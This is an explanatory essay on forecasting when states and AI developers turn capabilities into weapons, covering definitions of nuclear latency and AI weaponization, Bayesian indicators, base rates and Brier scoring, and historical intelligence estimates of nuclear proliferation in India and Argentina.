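# Forecasting when states and AI developers turn capability into weapons

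## What is being forecast and why the evidence is thin

Forecasting weaponization means estimating whether and when an actor that could make a weapon, such as a state, a company or a smaller group, will make one. Weaponization is the move from a general capability (the technology, people and materials an actor has) to a programme that makes or uses a weapon. Governments have worried about that move since the 1940s, when the first plans for controlling atomic energy had to address the military use of civilian nuclear plants. Artificial intelligence raises the question again because a farm and an artillery unit can use much the same image-recognition software.

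Most of those who could build a weapon do not. Fuhrmann and Tkach's (2015) dataset on the capacity to build nuclear bombs lists 31 countries that developed it between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which went on to acquire an arsenal. Forecasters in the 1960s had expected dozens of nuclear states, and Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* tries to explain why they never appeared. A forecaster would have been wrong about 21 of the 31 countries by predicting that all of them would acquire an arsenal, and about only 10 by predicting that none would, but those 10 cases mattered most.

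### The stages between a capability and its use

"Will this country go nuclear?" sounds like one question and is really several. A weapon usually passes through six stages:

- general capability: the actor has what it would need to start;
- decision: someone with the authority to do so chooses to build the weapon;
- development programme: people and money go into the weapon itself;
- test: the developers try it out and learn whether it works;
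- fielding: military units have it and can use it;
- use: someone employs it against an opponent.

Many years can separate one stage from the next. North Korea removed plutonium-bearing fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and tested its first weapon in 2006 (Sagan 2010, *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*). A forecast made in 1990 that the country would "have the bomb" within ten years would have been off by six years if that meant a test, but right almost at once if it meant obtaining plutonium.

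States also skip stages and go back through them. Most analysts believe that Israel fielded nuclear weapons without ever acknowledging a test. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s. A glossary from the Washington Institute, a think tank, defines "reversal" as a state halting part of its effort and settling, at least for a while, for keeping the option open, and "rollback" as a state giving up its ambitions. A forecast therefore needs an end date as well as a stage, because a forecast that South Africa would be a nuclear power would have been right for some years and then wrong.

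The probability also depends on which stage is being forecast. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a state has a 10% chance of deciding to build a weapon within ten years, that such a decision leads to a working programme 60% of the time, and that half of those programmes produce a fielded weapon. The chance of a fielded weapon is then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 3%. Two analysts who agree on all these numbers can appear to disagree if one publishes the 10% chance of a decision and the other publishes the 3% chance of a fielded weapon. Use is rarer still. Bennett's *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on how to study the risk of nuclear war, counts two uses of nuclear weapons, both in 1945, and twelve later episodes in which leaders contemplated using them.

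### Capability, intent, latency and hedging

Researchers have struggled to agree on which countries are capable of making a bomb, although capability looks easier to observe than intent because factories and reactors are hard to hide. Sagan traces the counts to their sources. Stephen Meyer, in a 1984 book, used a list of technical and economic indicators and concluded that 34 countries had the latent capability to make a bomb in 1982. He could not count nuclear engineers or explosives specialists directly, so he assumed a country had the engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and the specialists if it manufactured cars, or assembled cars and manufactured radios and televisions. Richard Stoll later extended the list and counted 48 countries for 1992. But Meyer had required a country to have its own uranium, while Stoll assumed that any country could buy it, so some of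 the increase may reflect the changed rule rather than a real change in countries' capabilities.

The indirect measures also failed for North Korea, which went on to build a bomb. By Stoll's criteria, it was incapable of building one in 1992 because it lacked nitric acid, chemical engineers, and a car and television industry, although it had already removed plutonium from its reactor. A refined version by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke still ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001. Sagan complains that these scholars measured what was easy to measure and neglected the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs.

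Public debate has been even less precise. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more knew how to make nuclear weapons, and that this would matter *if* they had the material. Greenpeace turned the remark into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months.

The share of capable states that built nuclear weapons depends on how strictly capability is defined. Lodgaard, in a note on a later book by Fuhrmann, reports that thirteen countries reached "partial" latency (they could produce bomb material in laboratory gram quantities), ten reached "full" latency (enough for at least one bomb), and another ten became armed. Those groups add up to the 33 countries that Fuhrmann gave as his total in a talk posted by UCLA. About 30% of capable states built weapons if all 33 count as capable,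 and 50% did if only the twenty that could make enough material for a bomb count. Both figures more or less support the claim that few capable states build weapons, but the difference is large for anyone who wants to use the number.

Latency is the usual name for having the means to build a weapon without having built it. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a report on a 2014 workshop in Washington, describes it as having many or all of the necessary technologies, facilities, materials and skills, short of full operational weaponization. The participants recognized that one cannot infer intentions from latency alone. For example, they widely credited Japan with a significant latent capability because of its civilian fuel cycle, but one argued that Japan had never decided to develop nuclear weapons and had pursued the technology for industrial and prestige reasons.

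A state that hedges deliberately keeps the option of a weapon open without deciding to build one. Levite places this strategy between pursuing a weapon and abandoning the attempt. In practice, one workshop participant said, a hedging state also works on the weapon side of the problem, beyond the materials and plants that latency involves. Some states may hedge as a step toward a bomb, others may do so to extract security promises from allies, and some may be content to stay where they are. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) points out that the literature on proliferation hardly discusses why a state would stop at the threshold, whether permanently or temporarily.

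*The Nature of Nuclear Hedging* proposes that outsiders distinguish hedging from innocent latency by looking at three things together: a country's technical programme, the story it tells about that programme, and its nuclear diplomacy. None of these settles the matter alone. Work on warheads and delivery systems would be better evidence of intent, but Pilat's report describes such evidence as hard to see and highly ambiguous when seen. Brazil's navy runs the country's fuel-cycle programme, but a participant objected that a programme run by the military is not necessarily a military programme.

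A deeper difficulty is that the intention may not exist yet. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that whether it started producing a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, treats this as an attempt to gain leverage from a bomb that did not exist. If the general meant it, a spy with access to every file in Belgrade would have found only a conditional plan, and a forecaster would have had to predict whether anyone would attack Yugoslavia.

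All this is a reason to use both kinds of evidence, and there is some support for doing so. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States checked a model by "back-casting", which meant feeding it data for a past year and comparing its output with what states were doing that year. Technical and social factors combined predicted proliferation better than either did alone.

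### When does an AI system count as a weapon?

An AI system has no equivalent of the nuclear warhead, so whether it counts as weaponized depends more on the definition used. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of American policy on AI exports, defines AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to do harm, which may be physical, psychological or digital, or to give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict. Substantial help towards either result also counts.

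Gupta and Reddie's definition covers any AI system that someone deliberately uses to do harm. It also covers systems that can design new pathogens, or write attacks on software flaws that nobody has yet discovered, whatever their developers intended. Gupta and Reddie include these systems because intent is hard to prove, and a regulator who waits for proof will be too late to prevent harm. The harmful use must be immediate or need only cheap modification, so the definition excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognize military targets. The definition does not depend on the amount of computing power behind a system.

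Gupta and Reddie's definition makes good sense for a regulator, but for a forecaster it merges two events, gaining an ability and choosing to use it, that the nuclear record shows to be far apart. In an invented case, a company finishes a model in January of year one that can pick out radar equipment on warships with no further training. In September a defence ministry decides to build it into a missile. The missile passes its trials in year two, ships carry it in year three, and a navy fires one in combat in year four. Under Gupta and Reddie's definition, weaponization happened in January of year one, before anyone in the military had heard of the model. If weaponization requires a decision and a programme, it happened that September, and if it requires use, it happened in year four. An analyst who had predicted "not before year two" would be wrong under the first two definitions and right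 under the third.

A wide definition also covers cases that never reach a battlefield. Gupta and Reddie cite research in which an AI system built for drug discovery proved easy to repurpose and generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds. If the modification was easy, then on a literal reading the system was already weaponized before anyone repurposed it. They may not intend this, since later in the same paper they give a narrower definition, in which a model can become a weapon through intentional development, modification or deployment for military effect. The asymmetric-advantage clause also widens the definition, since it can cover logistics and intelligence software that harms nobody directly but could plausibly change the outcome of a war.

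A claim such as "AI will be weaponized by 2028" can't be judged true or false until its author defines "weaponized." The wide definition isn't wrong, but a forecast that uses it is mostly about technology, while one that uses a narrow definition is mostly about decisions.

### What a warning sign is worth

An indicator is an observable sign that is more likely if an actor is moving toward a weapon than if it is not. How much more likely is what counts, and Bayes' rule turns that into a probability. Write $W$ for "this state is moving toward a weapon" and $S$ for "we have seen the sign". Then

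$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S \mid W)\,P(W) + P(S \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the states on a watch list begin a weapons programme in any given year. This is the base rate, which is how often the event happens among comparable cases. Suppose also that a certain sign, perhaps the purchase of a special kind of steel, appears in 80% of the states that begin a programme and 10% of those that don't. If an analyst sees the sign in one of the listed states, the chance that the state is beginning a programme is about 7%.

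Out of 1,000 state-years (one state watched for one year), 10 contain a new programme and 990 do not. The sign appears in 8 of the 10 and in 99 of the 990, so 8 of its 107 appearances, or about 7.5%, coincide with a new programme. That is more than seven times the base rate of 1%, but an analyst who raised the alarm every time the sign appeared would still be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The 99 appearances without a new programme are false positives (predicted events that did not happen), and the two programmes that began without the sign are false negatives.

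The weak point is that the sign also appears in 10% of innocent cases. For a sighting to raise the probability to one half, with the other numbers unchanged, that rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Dual-use purchases rarely meet that standard, because innocent buyers want the same goods. A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability to about 39%, but only if it is independent of the first, which a second report of the same shipment is not.

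The base rate matters just as much. If 5% of the watched states started a programme each year, the probability of a programme after the same sighting would be about 30%. An analyst who doesn't know whether the base rate is 1% or 5% therefore can't tell whether the probability is 7.5% or 30%, and watching steel purchases more carefully won't settle it.

An indicator's lead time is the interval between its appearance and the event it predicts. Early signs, such as a new reactor, tend to be common among states that never build a weapon. Preparations for a test are a more specific sign, but they may leave only weeks to act.

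### What twenty quiet years can show

Many questions about new weapons concern events that have never happened, so it isn't obvious where to get a base rate. For example, a kind of weapon may have been feasible for twenty years without anyone using it.

An observed frequency of zero does not show that the risk is zero. Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional way to get a nonzero estimate. If an event has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the rule puts the probability for the next trial at $(s+1)/(n+2)$. With no events in 20 years, that is 1/22, or about 4.5% a year. The rule assumes that before the first year every rate between 0 and 100% was equally plausible, which is a strange thing to believe about most weapons. A common alternative starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high rates and yields about 2.4%. With so little data, changing the starting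 point cuts the estimate by nearly half.

We can also put an upper bound on the annual rate. If the probability of an event is $p$ each year and the years are independent, the probability of twenty years without one is $(1-p)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 14%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 14% a year, so at that level of confidence, twenty years without an event are compatible with an average of about one every seven years.

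The same formula shows that twenty quiet years do little to settle a disagreement about the rate. An optimist who puts the rate at 1% a year would give them a probability of 82%, and a pessimist who puts it at 5% would give them 36%. The evidence favours the optimist by a little over two to one, which should lower a reasonable pessimist's estimate somewhat, but not all the way to the optimist's.

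An analyst could try to get more data by counting states separately. Thirty states over twenty years make 600 state-years, and Laplace's rule then gives about 0.17% per state per year. This is valid if the thirty states are alike and act independently of one another, but the chance that at least one of them acts next year is still close to 5%.

Bennett suggests close calls as another source of information. Besides his twelve episodes of contemplated use, he lists thirteen well-documented cases in which a nuclear weapon might have gone off by accident or without authorization. He does not expect such lists to produce precise estimates, and he thinks the known cases give something like a lower bound because the people involved have strong reasons to hide others. Bennett is writing about the use of weapons, and the nearest equivalent to a close call in acquiring them would be a programme that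 started and then stopped.

### Scoring a forecast

Once events have or have not happened, the Brier score measures how far off the forecasts were. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
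| Will state A test a weapon within five years? | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |
| Will state B start a programme within five years? | 30% | No (0) | 0.09 |
| Will company C sign a weapons contract within a year? | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.04 |

The average is 0.14 divided by 3, or about 0.047. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Answering 0% every time would have scored 0.33, despite being exactly right twice, because a 0% forecast for an event that happens scores 1.

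A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. Three forecasts are too few to measure this. Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful, because a forecaster who gives every state the base rate every year can be perfectly calibrated without identifying which state to watch.

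Brier scores and calibration are both hard to interpret when events are rare. Suppose one state out of 100 starts a programme. An analyst who gave every state 0% scores 0.0100, and one who gave every state 1% scores 0.0099. The scores are almost identical, although the first analyst had ruled out the event that occurred. A third analyst, who gave 30% to the state that started a programme and 1% to the rest, scores 0.0050. That score shows skill only when compared with the base-rate forecast's 0.0099, so a Brier score quoted without such a comparison means very little here. Calibration is also hard to judge, because if events have a 1% chance, a set of 100 such forecasts will contain no event 37% of the time.

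### Why the record is hard to use

The small number of cases is the most obvious problem. Ten countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and a researcher who tests a few dozen possible causes against ten cases will find some that fit by luck. The PNNL team included past years because so few states are in any stage of proliferation at one time. That gives a model more rows of data, but thirty years of one country's history provide weaker evidence than thirty separate countries would. Past causes also may not hold in the future. *Anticipating Rare Events* (Chesser, ed., 2008), a paper for American defence and security agencies, points out that these events result from human choice and advises readers to expect a range of possible futures rather than point predictions.

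Secrecy biases the available data. States hide their weapons work, so the record leaves out programmes that nobody discovered. It may also include programmes that never existed, since outsiders who see ambiguous activity can mistake hedging for pursuit of a weapon. Levite (2019) urges researchers to consider other explanations for apparent weapons activity and stresses the importance of obtaining good primary sources.

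To tell whether a sign came before a programme, a forecaster needs to know when the programme began. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) puts ambiguous start and completion dates first among the faults of the statistical literature, along with researchers' seldom checking whether their results hold with different dates. Some researchers use the year in which the top leader authorized the work. That rule is clear, but for undeclared programmes there is often no document showing when that happened. Because dates are ambiguous, Bleek (2017) lists plausible alternatives to his own codings in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* Even summaries of his paper differ on the number of programmes, with one giving seventeen and another sixteen.

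The cases also influence one another. A participant in Pilat's workshop argued that only an Argentine bomb could lead Brazil to build one. If that is right, the two countries are closer to one observation than to two, and counting state-years overstates the evidence. Restraint, like armament, can then come in clusters, so a long quiet period may end in several countries at once.

The last problem is that people may act on a forecast and change the outcome. Levite attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged would-be builders to hold back. If he is right, governments worked to prevent what some of the alarming forecasts of the 1960s predicted, so those forecasts may have been reasonable when they were made. Prevention can make a forecaster's score much worse. Suppose analysts give each of ten states a 60% chance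 of building a weapon, and six would do so if left alone. If governments respond to the warnings and stop three of the six, the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Analysts can try to avoid this by forecasting what will happen "if nobody intervenes", but those forecasts can be scored only when nobody does, and those cases are likely to be the ones that worried governments least.

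## Intelligence estimates of which states would build nuclear weapons

American intelligence agencies began to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons systematically in 1957, when the State Department asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) which countries might follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The agencies answered in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers that give policymakers the agencies' joint view. Enough of these papers are now public for historians to compare them with what the countries did.

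According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), analysts making the first estimate in 1957 were nearly certain that a growing number of countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next decade. They thought up to ten countries could make a few, and they gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb. They did not know that France had already made the basic decisions toward building one. By 1963, analysts expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, although they thought more and more countries would be capable of it. They were right, since only China and Israel acquired nuclear weapons in that period.

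### How verbal judgments became scores

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored seven of these estimates, issued between 1957 and 1966. He collected 253 judgments about whether a country intended, or would come to intend, to build nuclear weapons. He set aside 54 (about 21%) as too vague to score, leaving 199.

A judgment can sound informative and still be too vague to score. Sherman Kent, who headed the board that supervised the estimates, urged analysts in *Words of Estimative Probability* to settle on a few expressions of odds and use them consistently. In his example, a briefing officer calls an airfield "almost certainly" military, then adds that it is "possible" that the other side will turn it into a strategic base. "Almost certainly" commits the officer to a high probability, so his judgment would look bad if the airfield turned out to be civilian. "Possible"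 means only that the conversion is not out of the question, so no outcome would count against him. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* gives the same reading of "is possible" and "may be". Miller therefore left out judgments that rested on words such as "could", "might" or "possibly".

Miller turned the remaining judgments into probabilities. His online appendix shows that most of them received one of five values: 0, 20%, 75%, 95% or 100%. He interpreted the analysts' words to choose these numbers, and another reader might have chosen slightly different ones. His simplest measure depends much less on the exact numbers. It counts a judgment as correct if the analysts put the odds above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it did not.

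Miller judged the forecasts by whether a country pursued nuclear weapons, as coded by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, not by whether it tested or finished a bomb. Unless the analysts named a more specific period, Miller used ten years, because their instructions were to look ten years ahead. A prediction of pursuit therefore counted as correct even if the country later dropped its programme.

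Some of the probabilities are for restraint rather than proliferation. In the estimates from 1960 to 1966, 77 judgments carry odds above 50%, but Miller counts only 51 predictions of proliferation, so at least 26 of the 77 must have been predictions that a country would hold back. Many of the high probabilities in Miller's calibration tables therefore don't mean that a country was expected to go nuclear. A CIA paper of December 1964, which is outside Miller's sample, gives a similar judgment that the chances were better than even that Sweden would not start a weapons programme that decade.

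On the simple measure, the analysts were right 156 times out of 199, or 78%, but the average combines two very different periods.

| Year of estimate | Judgments scored | Too vague to score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 6 | 38.9% |
| 1958 | 25 | 8 | 56.0% |
| 1960 | 36 | 10 | 91.7% |
| 1961 | 32 | 7 | 81.3% |
| 1963 | 27 | 9 | 85.2% |
| 1964 and 1966 together | 61 | 15 | 86.9% |

### The false alarms stopped, but the misses continued

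Miller also reports how often predictions of proliferation and of restraint came true in each period. From those percentages one can work back to the number of judgments of each kind:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Country pursued weapons, analysts predicted it | 14 | 43 |
| Country pursued weapons, analysts did not predict it | 4 | 13 |
| Country did not pursue weapons, analysts predicted that it would | 18 | 8 |
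| Country did not pursue weapons, analysts predicted restraint | 7 | 92 |

The analysts' forecasts improved between the 1950s and the 1960s almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. Among countries that did not pursue nuclear weapons, the share they wrongly predicted would do so fell from 72% to 8%. They got no better at identifying the countries that mattered most, those that did pursue weapons, correctly predicting 78% of these cases in the 1950s and 77% in the 1960s.

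In 1957 and 1958, analysts predicted proliferation almost as often for countries that held back (72%) as for countries that went ahead (78%), so by Bayes' rule a prediction should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of whether a country would build nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, they predicted it nearly ten times as often for countries that went ahead as for those that held back, which made their predictions a good indicator by the standards of this subject.

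Brier scores, for which lower is better, show a similar pattern. Miller reports them for the countries that American intelligence had identified as targets in 1958, and compares them with the scores from giving every case the base rate. In 1957–58 the analysts scored 0.520, against 0.243 for the base rate. Their score was slightly worse than the 0.5 they would have averaged by tossing a coin to choose between 0% and 100% for each forecast. In 1960–66 they scored 0.065, against 0.230 for the base rate.

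The base rate is the share of all scored judgments in which the country did pursue weapons, which was 18 of 43 in the first period and 56 of 156 in the second. These shares reproduce Miller's two comparison scores. No analyst could have known either figure at the time, so the comparison is a little unfair to the analysts, and it is more impressive that they beat the base rate by so much in the 1960s.

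The analysts also became better calibrated. In the 1950s, 6 of the 14 events they treated as certain happened, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s. Events they rated 75% likely happened 35% of the time in the 1950s and 76% of the time in the 1960s, which is almost perfect calibration. They were still too sure of what would not happen, since 3 of the 35 events they gave no chance in the 1960s occurred.

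US intelligence badly misjudged Israel in 1964. *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (Burr, 2012) points out that the October estimate held that Israel's leaders had "probably" not yet decided whether to build nuclear weapons. The CIA paper of that December went further, judging that Israel had probably decided against building them. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel had a working nuclear weapon by May 1967.

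The 199 judgments are also much less evidence than they seem. They come from seven documents, and 86 of them concern five countries: West Germany, Japan, India, China and Sweden. An analyst who changed his mind about West Germany once, in 1960, and then repeated the new judgment would have turned a run of wrong answers into a run of right ones. Miller names seven countries that the analysts wrongly credited with weapons intentions at least twice in the 1950s and then assessed much better: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. It may therefore be fairer to describe the improvement as a change of mind about these seven countries than as a hundred correct judgments.

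The result holds under several checks. If Miller uses Philipp Bleek's dates for nuclear programmes instead of Singh and Way's, the share of correct judgments rises from 49% in the 1950s to 83% in the 1960s. If he counts only judgments about outcomes, and not those about the process leading to them, it rises from 55% to 91%. He also scored a 1974 estimate to see whether accuracy had fallen after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave states a reason to hide their work, and found 89% of its judgments correct. Two later estimates, from 1982 and 1985, cover only the next five years, so he did not compare them with the rest.

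### Did the analysts learn from their mistakes?

Miller's explanation is that the analysts learned from their mistakes, and records show that their work was reviewed. In October 1958, four months after the second estimate, the board that vetted the estimates held a post-mortem on it and concluded that the analysts were not getting the information they needed. The board found the sources on French plans inadequate and wanted more reporting from embassies, the military and the CIA. The State Department sent the post-mortem to its embassies. Some diplomats had already objected to particular judgments. The economics counsellor in Stockholm thought the estimate exaggerated Sweden's potential, although the Army attaché there mostly agreed with it. Miller also cites a 1960 CIA "validity study" that re-examined the 1958 estimate.

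If the analysts learned from this, they should have improved most on the countries they began to focus on, and Miller finds that they did. After controlling for factors such as alliances and regime type, he finds that accuracy rose between the two periods by about 70 percentage points for the countries identified as targets in 1958. It rose by about 14 points for the others, which could be due to chance.

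This is good evidence, but the analysts' record on the targets was so poor that almost any change would have improved it, which may explain part of the 70 points.

Miller tests several other explanations, and the most natural one, spy satellites, fits the evidence poorly. The United States introduced its Corona system in mid-1959, just before the estimates improved. But they improved mainly for allies in Europe and for Japan, while Corona's nuclear targets were China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea. Of those five, only China and Israel appear in the estimates both before and after 1958, and the analysts got better on China and worse on Israel. Analysts can also learn little from a photograph of a reactor about what its owner wants it for, and American analysts found the pictures of India's plants of little use on that question.

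Accuracy might have improved because better analysts replaced worse ones. Of the 13 members of Kent's board in 1957, 8 were still there in 1958, and accuracy rose by 17 points that year. The same proportion were there in 1960, by which time accuracy had risen another 36 points, so the larger gain came without comparable turnover. Miller does not consider this conclusive, because the junior analysts who did the drafting may have mattered more than the board, and nobody has their names.

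Treaties came too late to explain why the estimates improved in 1960. The partial ban on nuclear tests dates from 1963 and the NPT from 1968. The countries that analysts got better at forecasting had all signed nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States by 1957, when the estimates were still bad. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, but Kennedy took office in 1961, after the improvement.

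Miller finds no trend toward judgments too vague to score, which rules out the last alternative explanation, that the analysts only became more cautious in their wording. About 25% of judgments were too vague in 1957 and about 26% in 1964, and the lowest figure, under 15%, is from 1966. Giving fewer specific dates also explains little of the improvement. Judgments with a time frame more specific than ten years were wrong more often, as expected, but allowing for this reduces the overall improvement only from about 40 points to about 35.

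The analysts had become better at distinguishing countries that would pursue nuclear weapons from those that would not. Their predictions of proliferation fell from 74% of their scored judgments to 33%, and that change alone would have raised their score in a decade when few countries went nuclear. But if they had only become more reluctant to predict proliferation, they should also have missed more of the countries that did pursue weapons, and they did not.

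They also seem to have reasoned better. Miller compared the 1960s estimates on West Germany and Japan with what historians have since found. The analysts understood that West Germans doubted American protection but feared the Soviet reaction to a German bomb, and that Japan could keep the technical option of building a bomb without starting a weapons programme. But they gave too much weight to treaty restrictions in the German case and to public opposition in the Japanese one, and were slow to notice how much American pressure was restraining both countries.

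Learning is the best of these explanations, but the data don't show which kind of learning occurred. The analysts may have drawn better conclusions from the same sort of evidence, or they may have asked for and received better evidence.

### India, from "better than even" to no warning

Miller's totals show how often one country's analysts were right. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examines how American, British and West German intelligence assessed two ambiguous nuclear programmes, in India and Argentina. Both countries were interested in "peaceful nuclear explosions" (nuclear blasts for uses such as excavation) and both refused to join the NPT, but only India eventually built an arsenal.

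India moved toward nuclear weapons intermittently. Its government approved work on peaceful explosives in 1964 and shut the project down the same year. Scientists formally resumed work on a device in 1972 and exploded it in May 1974. India then did little to turn the device into a weapon. It seems to have committed to military explosives in 1980, and it decided on an arsenal in 1989.

In May 1964, the US State Department's intelligence bureau noticed that India was often changing the fuel in a Canadian-supplied reactor at Trombay, according to Business Insider's *US report says India was in a position to develop nuclear weapons*. Fuel that spends only a short time in a reactor yields plutonium better suited to bombs. The bureau concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose, but it had no evidence of a programme and expected that it would see some if one existed.

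China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. Five days later, American intelligence agencies put the chances at "better than even" that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within the next few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. India was the only state without nuclear weapons they considered likely to develop them (*Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade*, 1964, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

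The archive's summary of the next estimate, *The Likelihood of Further Nuclear Proliferation* (1966), describes both papers as overestimating the likelihood of an Indian bomb. But Bollfrass counts the CIA as correct for judging in December 1964 that there was a good chance India would "embark on a weapons program" in the next few years. Whether the forecasts were right depends on which stage of weapons development they are judged against. India was keeping the option of a weapon open in the mid-1960s, took almost ten years to produce an explosion, and took about fifteen more to decide on an arsenal.

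The British also overestimated India's abilities. In 1965 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's equivalent of the American estimates, reported that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of a decision. A few months later it changed "device" to "weapon". The head of India's nuclear programme had been saying publicly and privately that it would take 18 months. Bollfrass does not say that the committee took its figure from him, but the programme head had a budget to defend, which made him a poor independent source.

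In 1969 the committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct but of no use to anyone who relied on it. Later in 1969 the committee promised six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere and longer warning of a full-scale underground one. But it added that if India only wanted to show that it could set off a device, it could do so at short notice and probably conceal the preparations for some time, which is roughly what happened.

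American analysts' closest forecast of India's nuclear test came in August 1972. They put the odds at "roughly even" that India would conduct a test in the next several years and call it peaceful, and they thought the test could come anywhere from a few days to a year after the decision. India later did both, but the analysts had not judged a test more likely than not, and with a lead time that could be as short as a few days, they might have had no warning of one.

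The British committee wrote in December 1973 that India was unlikely to develop weapons unless China or Pakistan gave it a reason to, but that it "may" develop explosives for peaceful purposes. Bollfrass calls this prescient, and in a sense it was, because India carried out its test five months later. But nobody could score that statement under Miller's rules, because "may" would have been just as true if India had done nothing.

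US intelligence gave no warning of India's nuclear test in May 1974. American attention to India's nuclear program had declined after 1972, and the official post-mortem blamed the subject's low priority and poor communication between intelligence collectors and analysts. A few reports had pointed to India's intentions, but analysts paid them little attention and collectors did not follow them up, because each collector assumed that finding hard evidence was mainly someone else's job.

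Analysts in all three countries made an equally damaging mistake when they assumed that India would honour the restrictions it had accepted on nuclear equipment bought abroad. Indian officials had openly said that a peaceful underground explosion would not violate their agreements with suppliers. The plutonium for the test came from the Canadian reactor. British intelligence had considered that India might evade the restrictions there, but removed that possibility from its assessment before sharing it with allied agencies.

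After India's 1974 test, analysts overcorrected. The British thought India was very unlikely to stop at one explosion, and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, also expected more tests. India didn't test again until 1998. In October 1974, American analysts judged it more likely than not that India would arm itself and thought it might already have begun. India made that decision fifteen years later. Nonproarchive's *Special National Intelligence Assessment* (2023) describes a later update of the American estimate, which includes a category for states that want a limited explosive capability without the slow work of weaponization. This category fits India in 1974 much better than the original judgment did.

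### Argentina's secret plant

In 1978 Argentina's military government began building a uranium enrichment plant in secret near Pilcaniyeu. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, and the same kind of plant can in principle produce both the low share that most power reactors need and the high share needed for bombs. About a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. Argentina had also separated small amounts of plutonium outside international inspection, and between 1980 and 1982 it tried to make plutonium metal, the form a bomb requires. It refused to join the NPT and did not become a party to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. In 1982 it lost a war to Britain, which had nuclear weapons.

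Many scholars have taken Argentina's secret enrichment plant as evidence of weapons intent. Bollfrass, drawing on the political scientist Jacques Hymans, thinks this is probably wrong. The plant's layout was not suited to highly enriched uranium, and the low-enriched product was likely meant for ship propulsion. The secrecy and the refusal of inspections fit a nationalist reaction to American attempts to control nuclear trade. Argentina itself announced the plant in November 1983, before it had enriched any uranium there. A few months later the government cut the nuclear commission's budget deeply, which would have been unlikely if it were pursuing a bomb.

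Some historians still argue that Argentina wanted the bomb and that American pressure stopped it. A plant built for ships would also have given a later government a start on a weapon.

All three intelligence services failed to report the plant before Argentina announced it, but they mostly judged Argentina's intentions well. The British wrote in May 1979 that Argentina was nearing the capability to make nuclear weapons but that they had no evidence that it intended to start a programme. American analysts concluded after the 1982 war that a bomb would not be worth the effort, given Argentina's defence needs. The BND described the country's facilities accurately in 1974 but missed the plutonium that Argentina had already separated. It grouped Argentina with Israel and South Africa as a developing state that could build weapons fairly soon. By 1984 American analysts tended to overstate the danger.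 They overlooked that Argentina had abandoned much of the programme, and they were too pessimistic about its willingness to accept treaties and inspections.

The CIA claimed in a 1985 paper that it had known about the plant since 1981, although its earlier papers did not mention the plant. According to a former Argentine official, however, an American embassy official asked to visit the site because of satellite pictures, and the Argentines staged a camouflaged tour for him. The American documents that might settle this are still secret.

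If the analysts had found the plant in 1979, they would probably have become more suspicious, as later scholars did, and their assessment would have become less accurate. Their reasoning would still have been sound, because a secret enrichment plant is more likely in a country that wants a bomb than in one that doesn't.

### What more information did and did not do

It is natural to think that an agency that knows more will forecast better. Bollfrass finds that this holds for capability. The more analysts knew about a country's plants, the better they described them, and West Germany, with much weaker spying than the United States or Britain, understood Argentina's facilities well because German firms had helped to build them. (In an article for Good Authority he reports that agencies in general do *worse* on programmes that rely on imports. The two findings are compatible if the advantage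 goes mainly to the exporter.)

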